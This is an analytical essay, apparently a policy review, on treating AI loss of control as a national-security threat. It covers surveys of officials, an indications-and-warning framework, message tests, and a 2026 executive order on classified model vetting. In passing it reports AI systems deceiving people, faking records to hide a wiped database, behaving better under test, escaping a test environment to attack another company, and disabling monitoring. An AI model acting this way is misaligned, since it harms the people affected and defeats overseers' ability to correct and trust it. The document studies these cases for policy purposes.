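When security officials were asked for the top three threats that AI poses to national security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51 percent. Thirty-nine percent chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, and the same share chose security flaws in the AI systems themselves. In this ranking, officials did look for an enemy, as critics of the security framing expect.

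Respondents could have understood loss of control and still thought that misuse was nearer. When the institute asked about military uses of AI, the top concern was that AI would speed up operations until commanders could no longer keep up. Sixty-two percent put this in their top three, and it ranked above the worry that adversaries' AI would erode American superiority. Forty-two people, mostly defense and weapons specialists, also answered questions about nuclear weapons. In their comments, they feared an accidental war, set off by a false warning or a misreading during a crisis, more than a deliberate attack. Deudney doubted that security institutions could deal with harm that nobody intends, but these practitioners, at least as individuals, worry about it a good deal.

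None of the 42 people the institute surveyed, mostly cybersecurity experts, were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Twenty-eight percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent were not confident or thought regaining control might be impossible. Nearly half said it depended entirely on how the system was built and deployed.

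Most respondents (54 percent) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. Only 2 percent strongly prioritized speed over safety, although the Pentagon's strategy had done roughly that in January. Another 27 percent leaned towards speed, 32 percent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritized it, and 38 percent wanted a balance. A majority (61 percent) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, but respondents rated international coordination last among ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, behind testing and technical safeguards.

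### Red lines

The institute also asked which uses of AI should be off-limits, to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not autonomously control nuclear command and communications | 89% |
| AI may not start military actions that could lead to escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
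| No autonomous escalation of a military operation | 65% |
| No lethal action without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The two lowest figures are for uses that roughly match the two Anthropic refused to allow. A slim majority of these practitioners agreed with the company on each.

The nuclear line has come closest to becoming law. In July 2026, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The institute published its survey two months later, so the survey can't have influenced the committee. Biden's 2024 framework had also required humans in such decisions, which suggests that security officials have long agreed on this, largely independently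 of recent warnings about AI.

All seven red lines restrict what people may delegate to AI, so they would not stop a company from training a system it could not control. A question more relevant to that risk was which of four combinations of autonomy and generality developers should prioritize. Only 10 percent of respondents chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, the combination leading AI companies are pursuing.

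That question resembles an argument by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey. He thinks developers should not build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence unless they can guarantee its security, and that tools lacking one of the three are much safer. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and there is no sign that they did. But how a funder divides up a subject can influence a questionnaire without anyone intending it.

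### What the sample can show

More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. More of them named technology policy as an area of expertise (55 percent) than defense and weapons (35 percent). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit that they probably reached too many people who already consider AI important. They also note, as smaller problems, that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favor those near the top, and that people may give more respectable answers to an interviewer.

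Shanahan and Reiner are less careful in the foreword, where they write that the size of the sample kept it from being "overly biased in either direction". A sample's size doesn't prevent bias. If the institute had found a thousand people through the same networks, they would probably have had the same slant.

The survey is decent evidence that people can worry about loss of control and remain respectable members of the national security world, at least in the part that deals with AI. It can't show how common the worry is elsewhere in that world, such as among officers who buy ships or analysts who study Russia. It also can't show that security language persuaded anyone, because the institute didn't record what respondents thought before they took up AI policy, and some may have taken it up because they were already worried.

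It is still reasonable to care what these 111 people think. The institute points out that they are the sort of people who write threat assessments and sit on the committees that coordinate policy between agencies. Someone like them would probably draft the memo if a government decided to treat loss of control as a threat.

The last answers came in on July 15, six days before OpenAI published its first account of an attack by its models on another company, Hugging Face. The 33 percent is therefore not a reaction to that summer's incidents. This is easy to forget because the institute discusses the answers alongside those incidents. Repeating the survey would give some idea of how much a real event changes minds, compared with years of briefings.

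In their comments, many respondents complained about the institutions around them. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." A smaller group said that loss of control gets too little attention and that no legal framework or process exists for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. Others thought that leaders already focus too much on risk, or that AGI is a useless concept for making policy. Shanahan and Reiner were surprised that so many practitioners had reached what the two of them consider the right verdict, with so little effect on the institutions that need to act. If Shanahan and Reiner are right, advocates who spend their time convincing individual officials may be working on the wrong problem.

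### Borrowing a method from the intelligence services

After the Second World War, American intelligence officers developed a method called "indications and warning" to detect preparations for an attack, such as troop movements or missile deployments, early enough to respond. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed in February that the method be applied to AI. The same institute published this paper, with a different funder, after four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers and two crisis exercises that convinced it that policymakers knew little about the subject.

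The method depends on distinguishing indicators from indications. An *indicator* is something that analysts decide in advance to look for, such as fuel trains moving towards a border. An *indication* is evidence that it is happening, such as a photograph of the trains. The paper lists seven indicators for AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training) and gradual drift in behavior.

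Unauthorized resource acquisition is the easiest to follow through the whole process. The customer database and the password below are invented.

1. Analysts begin with the outcome they fear, a system that its operators can't stop, and ask what it would need. It would probably need computing power, access to networks or human helpers.
2. They turn this into an indicator: the system seeks resources beyond those its operators authorized.
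3. They list the traces it would leave, such as unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, or data going where it should not.
4. Someone checks the records for those traces. Suppose a model that answers questions about a customer database tries to obtain an administrator's password. Once analysts have ruled out dull explanations, such as a badly written instruction, they have an indication.
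5. They set a warning level from 0 to 5. If such behavior has appeared only in laboratories, the level is 1. An isolated case in a deployed product makes it 2, and a consistent pattern across several deployments makes it 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.
6. The level sets off a response that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as cutting off the model's access.

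Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cover the indicators thoroughly but leave practical ways to reduce the risk to later publications. This is a serious gap, because the survey respondents who worried most about loss of control complained that nobody had a process for acting on a warning.

The levels are also ambiguous. The paper describes the coding assistant that wiped a production database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake records to hide the damage, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. It classes this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case shows signs of level 4 ("severe") because it combines three indicators with concealment and real harm, but it also fits level 2 ("medium") because it was an isolated incident in a deployed product. An official using these levels would not know whether to alert the minister. The paper takes no position on which level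 applies today.

It collects eleven such findings and claims that all seven indicators have already appeared, though it labels none of the eleven as unauthorized resource acquisition. The closest is a pre-release test of GPT-4, in which the model recruited a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

The proposal still appeals to anyone who wants officials to plan for a threat without a foreign enemy. The American military defines an indicator by an adversary's intentions or capability. In the proposal, the adversary is the AI system, and China has no part. Officials can also start watching for indicators before they agree on how likely the danger is, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make it a priority.

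An intelligence agency can photograph a foreign army's rail yard by satellite without permission, but the records that would reveal a misbehaving AI model belong to its developer or its customers, so the agency would need their cooperation or a law to get them. Some models also behave better when they recognize a test, as OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025, so a record with no sign of misbehavior could mean that a model is safe or that it is hiding something. Intelligence analysts' long experience with adversaries who hide things may be one of the more useful things they could bring. The paper acknowledges that new dangers may arise in ways nobody has listed, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond to a warning.

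The paper cites the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal as evidence that policymakers now see loss of control as a genuine national security concern. The bill shows only that two senators held this view five months before the paper came out. The paper is a think tank's proposal and did not commit any agency to spend money or monitor anything.

Steven Kelly came from the national security community he was addressing. He had worked on cybersecurity and emerging technology at the National Security Council after a career in the FBI. In *National Security & Defense*, a talk at a conference in Washington in May 2025, Kelly (2025) asked whether AI itself might become a threat to national security. He drew on Aguirre's ideas and urged his listeners to plan for loss of control. He also reported that some attendees doubted that the danger was real, or that policymakers could manage it while companies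 had such strong reasons to build AGI.

In the same talk, Kelly said American forces were adopting AI cautiously, under experienced commanders, and worried that Xi Jinping might trust AI more than his own untested generals. He may be right about Xi, but as Deudney would have predicted, even an official who takes loss of control seriously found it easier to imagine in China than in the United States.

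### The head of MI5

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in his annual speech on October 16, 2025, that his service needed to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but The Independent reports that he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm.

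He distinguished this danger from misuse. According to NewsX, he had already described how terrorists use AI for propaganda and to study targets, and how hostile states use it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks. He then turned to systems that might escape control without any terrorist or state directing them. Critics fear that security officials will lose this distinction, but here the head of a security service made it before an invited audience.

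McCallum's remarks on loss of control were a small part of his speech. In *'A new era'*, Paton Walsh (2025) reported the speech for CNN as a warning about hostile states, citing a 35 percent rise in a year in the number of people MI5 was investigating for possible work for foreign governments. McCallum also described a near-record volume of terrorism investigations. An agency with that workload can sincerely believe in a future danger and still assign very few people to it.

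The Independent also reported that British spies had begun work on the potential risk from rogue AI. This apparently went beyond an endorsement, but "begun work" could mean anything from a new department to two analysts doing background reading. Britain's new money for investigating rogue AI agents came only in October 2026, and the incidents of that summer explain the funding better than a speech from a year earlier.

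### Retired officials and the call for a ban

Six days after McCallum's speech, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could develop it "safely and controllably", CyberScoop reported. The signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

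Mullen and Rice signed alongside scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders, according to *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025). The list had almost 65,000 signatures by the time of a later Future of Life Institute newsletter, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties. In its press release, the institute listed Mullen first among the notable names, as a national security figure.

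The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) warns mainly of a threat to humanity, not to national security. Its preamble mentions national security risks once, in a list that runs from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction. The remedy would bind American companies as much as Chinese ones. Two people who once advised presidents on war signed the statement, which is a small piece of evidence that security professionals can hear such a warning as something other than a call to beat China.

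But Mullen and Rice had left office years before they signed. A retired admiral can endorse a ban without having to enforce it, defend it to a president or explain what happens if China carries on. Serving officers usually can't sign such statements at all, so we can't tell from the list whether they agree. The statement also didn't lead to the Pentagon committee that Congress ordered two months later, because Senator Rounds had already proposed it in July.

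These endorsements are also less independent of one another than they look. The Future of Life Institute organized the statement and supported the survey, and Kelly borrowed from one of its leading thinkers. This overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make Mullen or the 111 practitioners insincere, but an official who comes across all three has mostly heard from one organization's network. McCallum's speech is the only one of these appeals from a serving head of a security service.

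## Tests of security messages on the public

Advocates who call loss of control a security threat expect people who hear it described that way to support more action than people who hear it described as an accident or a danger to humanity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not test wording, so their survey can't show whether the advocates are right. Since 2025 several groups have tested messages about AI risk on the public, but they have learned more about jobs and extinction than about national security. Public reactions matter even to advocates who only want to brief generals, because Congress would have to pass any rule meant to outlast a presidential memorandum.

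### How a message test works

In a message test, researchers show randomly assigned groups different wordings of a case and compare their responses. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 3,000 Americans to three groups. The first reads that an AI system its operators can't shut down would threaten national security. The second reads about the same system, but the text presents the problem as an industrial accident. The third, the control group, reads nothing about AI. Everyone then answers the same question, such as whether the government should test powerful models before companies release them. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, party and everything else, so a large enough difference in their answers probably comes from the text.

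With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.24 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent threshold, about 4.4 points. The researcher can't tell a smaller difference from chance. In an invented example, support is 55 percent in the security group, 52 percent in the accident group and 50 percent in the control group. The security message did better than no message, but there is no good evidence that it did better than the accident message.

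Comparing parties requires many more respondents. If a third of each group are Republicans, the threshold among Republicans is about 7.6 points. The two parties' reactions would have to differ by about 11 points to show that a message moved Republicans more than an equal number of Democrats, and a paragraph of text rarely shifts opinion that much.

To test the critics' worry, researchers also need to ask whether people support building models faster than China does. A security message might raise support for that as well as for testing models, and an advocate who asked only about testing would report a success.

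The wordings being compared should differ in only one respect, which is difficult to achieve. The LessWrong post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* uses a scenario in which China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, China is about to give it control of the military, and a leader's advisers unanimously recommend a strike. Respondents react to China, runaway AI and the advisers all at once. They also need to understand what the message is about. The FrameWorks Institute's earlier research had found that the public had a poor grasp of AI, so before running the experiments described in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute surveyed 250 people in a pilot to find a workable definition.

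Surveying people before and after they hear a message is easier than randomly assigning them to different messages, but much less informative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk on extinction. They had chosen to come, and no second group heard a different talk, so the survey can't show whether presenting the danger another way would have worked better.

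### Jobs, children and weapons

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues came fairly close to comparing a security message with other messages. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

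Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did very well. The weapons messages had a "modest" effect and were strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

This result gives the security framing some support, since the theme nearest to national security beat extinction and appealed to conservatives. But that theme, weapons of mass destruction, is closer to misuse than to loss of control, because a person normally aims such a weapon. The test also had no control group. Respondents had to pick a winner even if they would never sign a petition about AI, and a message that finished last might still persuade people who heard it alone. Trippenbach and colleagues had respondents choose between messages because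 people who rate them one by one tend to give them all high marks. Their method is a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to select the best message from a set.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. One good or bad sentence could have had a similar effect on the weapons theme. The researchers also suspected that world events had raised that theme's score. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, and two other organizations. The paper lists no outside funder.

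Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a proper randomized trial. In ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, the lab says it tested 11 arguments on 3,467 participants to see which harms move people from concern to action. According to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the participants were British adults and the lab had registered its plan in advance. The post gives these scores for willingness to act:

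| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score of 100 suggests that the lab scored the other harms relative to the top one, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but that figure covers the whole study, not any single argument.

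None of these four harms is a security threat in the usual sense, but the lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, listed AI warfare among the harms the lab might test, along with surveillance, job losses and existential risk. The proposal asked for $52,750 and named the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation among the lab's recent funders.

Messages about jobs did best in the American test but did much worse than messages about the environment in the British one. The two countries may differ, but the American test included no environmental messages. Any claim that security is a strong or weak message therefore depends on which other messages it was tested against.

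Messages about extinction did badly in both tests, which is a problem for anyone who prefers to appeal to humanity rather than the nation. But both tests were about getting people to act, and a message can change people's views without leading them to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms.

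Vividness can matter more than the theme. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a test of several stories about AI. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, even though that story was hypothetical and the others came from the news. The weapon theme did very well in that test but only modestly in the American ranking, most likely because the story had a victim. A moving story about national security might likewise beat a dry paragraph about extinction, and an advocate could easily credit the word "security" for the result.

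### A real incident

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first script, they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

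Between the rounds, more details came out about the OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Several brought up *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

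This is useful evidence about loss of control because the story was about AI systems, not terrorists or China. It is still much weaker than an experiment. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Any of these changes might have helped, and Engagious had no control group. It also doesn't report the size of its groups or who paid for the work.

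In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. These included testing by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips. If voters in general respond the same way, advocates may not need to convince them that AI could escape human control before proposing rules to prevent it. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, so the choice of policy may matter as much as the description of the threat.

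### What polls can add

Polls ask everyone the same questions, so they measure what people already think and not what a message does to them. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support was lowest, at 59 percent, for having the government test the most capable models for national security risks. Mandatory safety testing before release got 71 percent. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also gives results by party:

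| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| National security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| Coordination with other countries on standards | 55% | 49% |

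The security label may lose support among Democrats without gaining any among Republicans, who also preferred plain "safety" testing by seven points. That would weaken the case of advocates who expect the label to unite the parties. But the questions also differed in other ways, since one was about mandatory testing before release and the other was about testing by the federal government, which some voters distrust regardless of what it is testing for.

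The nine-point difference between the parties on national security testing is also uncertain. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. With a margin that wide, two groups of about 340 people, the number of Republicans in the poll, would need to differ by roughly 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

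The very high support for an off switch should be read with similar care. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement and gave no argument against it. In the second row, voters had to accept or reject two claims together, that the risk is serious and that Congress should act. Other questions about loss of control give lower and sometimes contradictory figures. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about it was steady at around 60 percent in various polls, including the Seismic Foundation's. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the same foundation for a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years.

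### Whether talk of China makes people want rules or speed

Many voters seem to want both stricter AI rules at home and a lead over China. In March 2025 the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter domestic rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow down China's progress. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found both views across party lines.

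Other polls suggest that people put safety ahead of speed when they have to choose. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults in a Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent put speed first. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose main interest is American competitiveness, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this answer. But the question didn't say that slower development might let China win.

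MacKenzie's *Poll* announced a Morning Consult survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation in which 76 percent of voters thought foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the United States. This fear is about misuse rather than loss of control.

Some conservative men in the dial tests were torn between these views. They worried that rules for American companies would do nothing to restrain China. According to Engagious, most of them still supported a binding international agreement and did not ask for a race. The group was small, but its responses raise the possibility that fear of China leads some people to want China bound by the same rules, which both advocates and critics tend to neglect.

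*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has better evidence for this, from an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between policies with randomly varied features. They preferred safety to innovation, and they favored international rules more strongly when the AI was military. So a military subject doesn't automatically make the public nationalistic, although asking about military AI differs from warning that AI threatens the nation.

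*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of about 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, supports the critics. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest this may reflect a security dilemma, in which people who fear a dangerous technology want their own side to have it. But they also note that people who rate AI as very risky may simply think it is important. The survey compared people who already held different views and didn't test the effect of changing those views, so it can't show that frightening the public about AI would increase support for military AI.

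None of these studies added a mention of China to one group's message and then measured support for both regulation and speed. Such a test would be simple and cheap. If the public holds both views, the result might depend mostly on which policy the message promotes. In 2025, as Abiri recounts, Senator Ted Cruz used the rivalry to argue for speed, saying the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

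### The parallel with climate change

Researchers have been testing security messages about climate change for longer than about AI. In 2012 Myers and colleagues published an experiment that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. The security version appeared to anger some people who already doubted that climate change was a serious problem. They may have suspected that someone was using the army's prestige to sell them a policy they disliked. Advocates of security language usually hope to persuade these doubters.

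A message about AI that pleases half its audience and angers the other half can appear to have no effect on average. Researchers should therefore plan in advance to analyze skeptical audiences separately and recruit enough skeptics to do so. They should ask about anger as well as agreement.

Security messages about AI may not provoke the same anger as those about climate change. Americans had been arguing about climate change along party lines for years by 2012, whereas Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most of the AI Policy Institute's questions in 2026. The weapons messages in the American ranking did best with Trump voters, which does not suggest a backlash. But if AI becomes a partisan subject, messages that worked in 2026 might annoy the people they worked on.

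Climate researchers now also run "megastudies", which test many interventions in one experiment. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study public, political and financial advocacy. The design would also suit AI risk, where it could compare accident, extinction, China and national security wordings on the same people at the same time. That would avoid the problem of jobs messages winning only where environmental messages were absent. It could also vary the messenger, since a retired general and an AI executive might get different reactions to identical words. The conservatives who were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei may have been rejecting the speakers.

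### Officials, lasting effects and opposing arguments

All of these experiments and polls used members of the public, so they are poor guides to how a colonel or a Senate aide would react. The extinction message came last with the British public, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred members of Britain's Parliament to back AI safety measures. However, nobody gave a similar group of members a security message for comparison.

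Officials are hard to test because there are so few of them. If Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had given half of their 111 practitioners one wording and half another, they could have distinguished a difference from chance only if it was about 19 percentage points or more. Testing an aide from each of the 535 voting members' offices in Congress would lower that threshold to about 8.5 points, but researchers are unlikely to persuade every office to take part. A more realistic approach might be to vary the wording of briefings that officials would receive anyway and count how many ask for a second meeting.

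These studies also don't show how long a message's effect lasts, which matters because legislation takes months or years. The American ranking and the dial tests recorded immediate reactions, and a person who signs a petition at the end of a study may have forgotten it a week later. Researchers could question the same people again after a month, but this would cost more and some participants would drop out.

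Another problem is that a real audience hears from both sides. Engagious tested a rival script that promised cures, abundant food and a booming economy, and its participants found many of the claims hard to believe. But the script did not include the argument that regulation would let China win. Senators and AI companies make that argument to security officials, and some of the conservative men had thought of it themselves.

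## The classified vetting of frontier models under the June 2026 order

In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, most voters wanted mandatory safety testing of AI models before release. That month President Trump signed an executive order, EO 14409, that instead set up voluntary tests of the models' hacking ability, which the government keeps secret. Critics of the security framing had expected secrecy to be one of its drawbacks. The order offers a way to examine that drawback, because CAISI had been publishing some of its test results until then.

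### How Mythos changed White House policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that appeared to be good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, also met technology companies and their trade groups. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

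Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, with technology executives watching, but he canceled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed a very similar order without a ceremony. The only substantive difference the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found was that the final order gives the government 30 days of early access to a model, down from 90 in the draft. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

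The race with China weakened this safeguard, as critics of the security framing would predict, but did not eliminate it. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled" a year earlier.

### What the order tells agencies and companies to do

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

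1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.
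3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
5. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their own defenses.

Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. News reports often described the period as ending with the model's public release instead.

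Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models, but this doesn't limit the government's other powers. On June 12, ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau had never used its export powers in a comparable way, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that was suing for records about the review. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to government-vetted partners.

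A developer can still legally refuse the review, but since June 12 any developer thinking of refusing has had to consider what else the government might do.

### How far hacking tests cover loss of control

EO 14409 does not mention AI systems that escape their operators. Its section on crime directs the attorney general to pursue anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, which assumes a person sent the agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

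Hacking tests are still relevant to loss of control, because an AI system that tried to escape its operators would probably need to break out of the computers it was running on, steal passwords and copy itself elsewhere. A model that is bad at hacking is therefore easier to contain. The NSA's tests may give a rough idea of how much damage a loss of control could do, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is.

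Under the order's wording, the NSA would designate a hypothetical model that is a superb hacker but stops whenever its operators tell it to. The agency could ignore a mediocre hacker that switches off its monitoring whenever the monitoring gets in the way of a task.

The review also happens late, since a developer lends its model to the government shortly before release. A model can misbehave earlier, while the developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

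The order does not limit what the government can look for during the 30 days. Once the NSA has designated a model for its hacking ability, other testers could check whether it deceives people or resists being shut down. Any instructions to do this would be in the detailed framework, which the White House has not published, so people outside the government can't tell whether the review covers loss of control.

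A columnist at Semafor doubted that the vetting would matter much, arguing that no laboratory, nonprofit or agency can dispel the fear that AI might one day escape human control. He is right that no test can certify a model as safe, but testers can find warning signs and measure some of them, as the British institute's work on self-replication shows.

### A framework that stayed secret

The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, and the White House said the work was finished by then. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to make it public. Reporters learned that it covers only the top products of American developers and leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall an open model after release, so excluding them leaves a gap in protection against loss of control, though a smaller one as long as the most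 capable American models are closed.

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the program. It sued on September 1 and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

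*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes a letter of October 30 in which the government said it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. The framework was still unpublished when the article appeared on November 6.

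The first exemption is surprising because Trump's order requires agencies to classify the benchmarking but not the framework, which officials had already described to two companies. Protect Democracy had argued from these facts that the framework was probably unclassified. The government might reply that a seven-page document about which models to test would reveal something about the tests. That could justify redacting some lines, but it is harder to see how it justifies withholding all of them.

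### How CAISI stopped publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the June order into effect. The story also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House had also told CAISI to take down the May announcement of its testing agreements.

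The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but later events support its account. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, reported in November that the office had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun to ask why. If the halt was supposed to last only until the framework was ready, it had lasted three months longer than intended.

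The Journal's sources described a struggle among officials over who would control testing. Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, while other officials thought the order had told a new group to do CAISI's work. Nobody in the story claimed that a CAISI report had helped an attacker. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the industry. Cairncross lost his job in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

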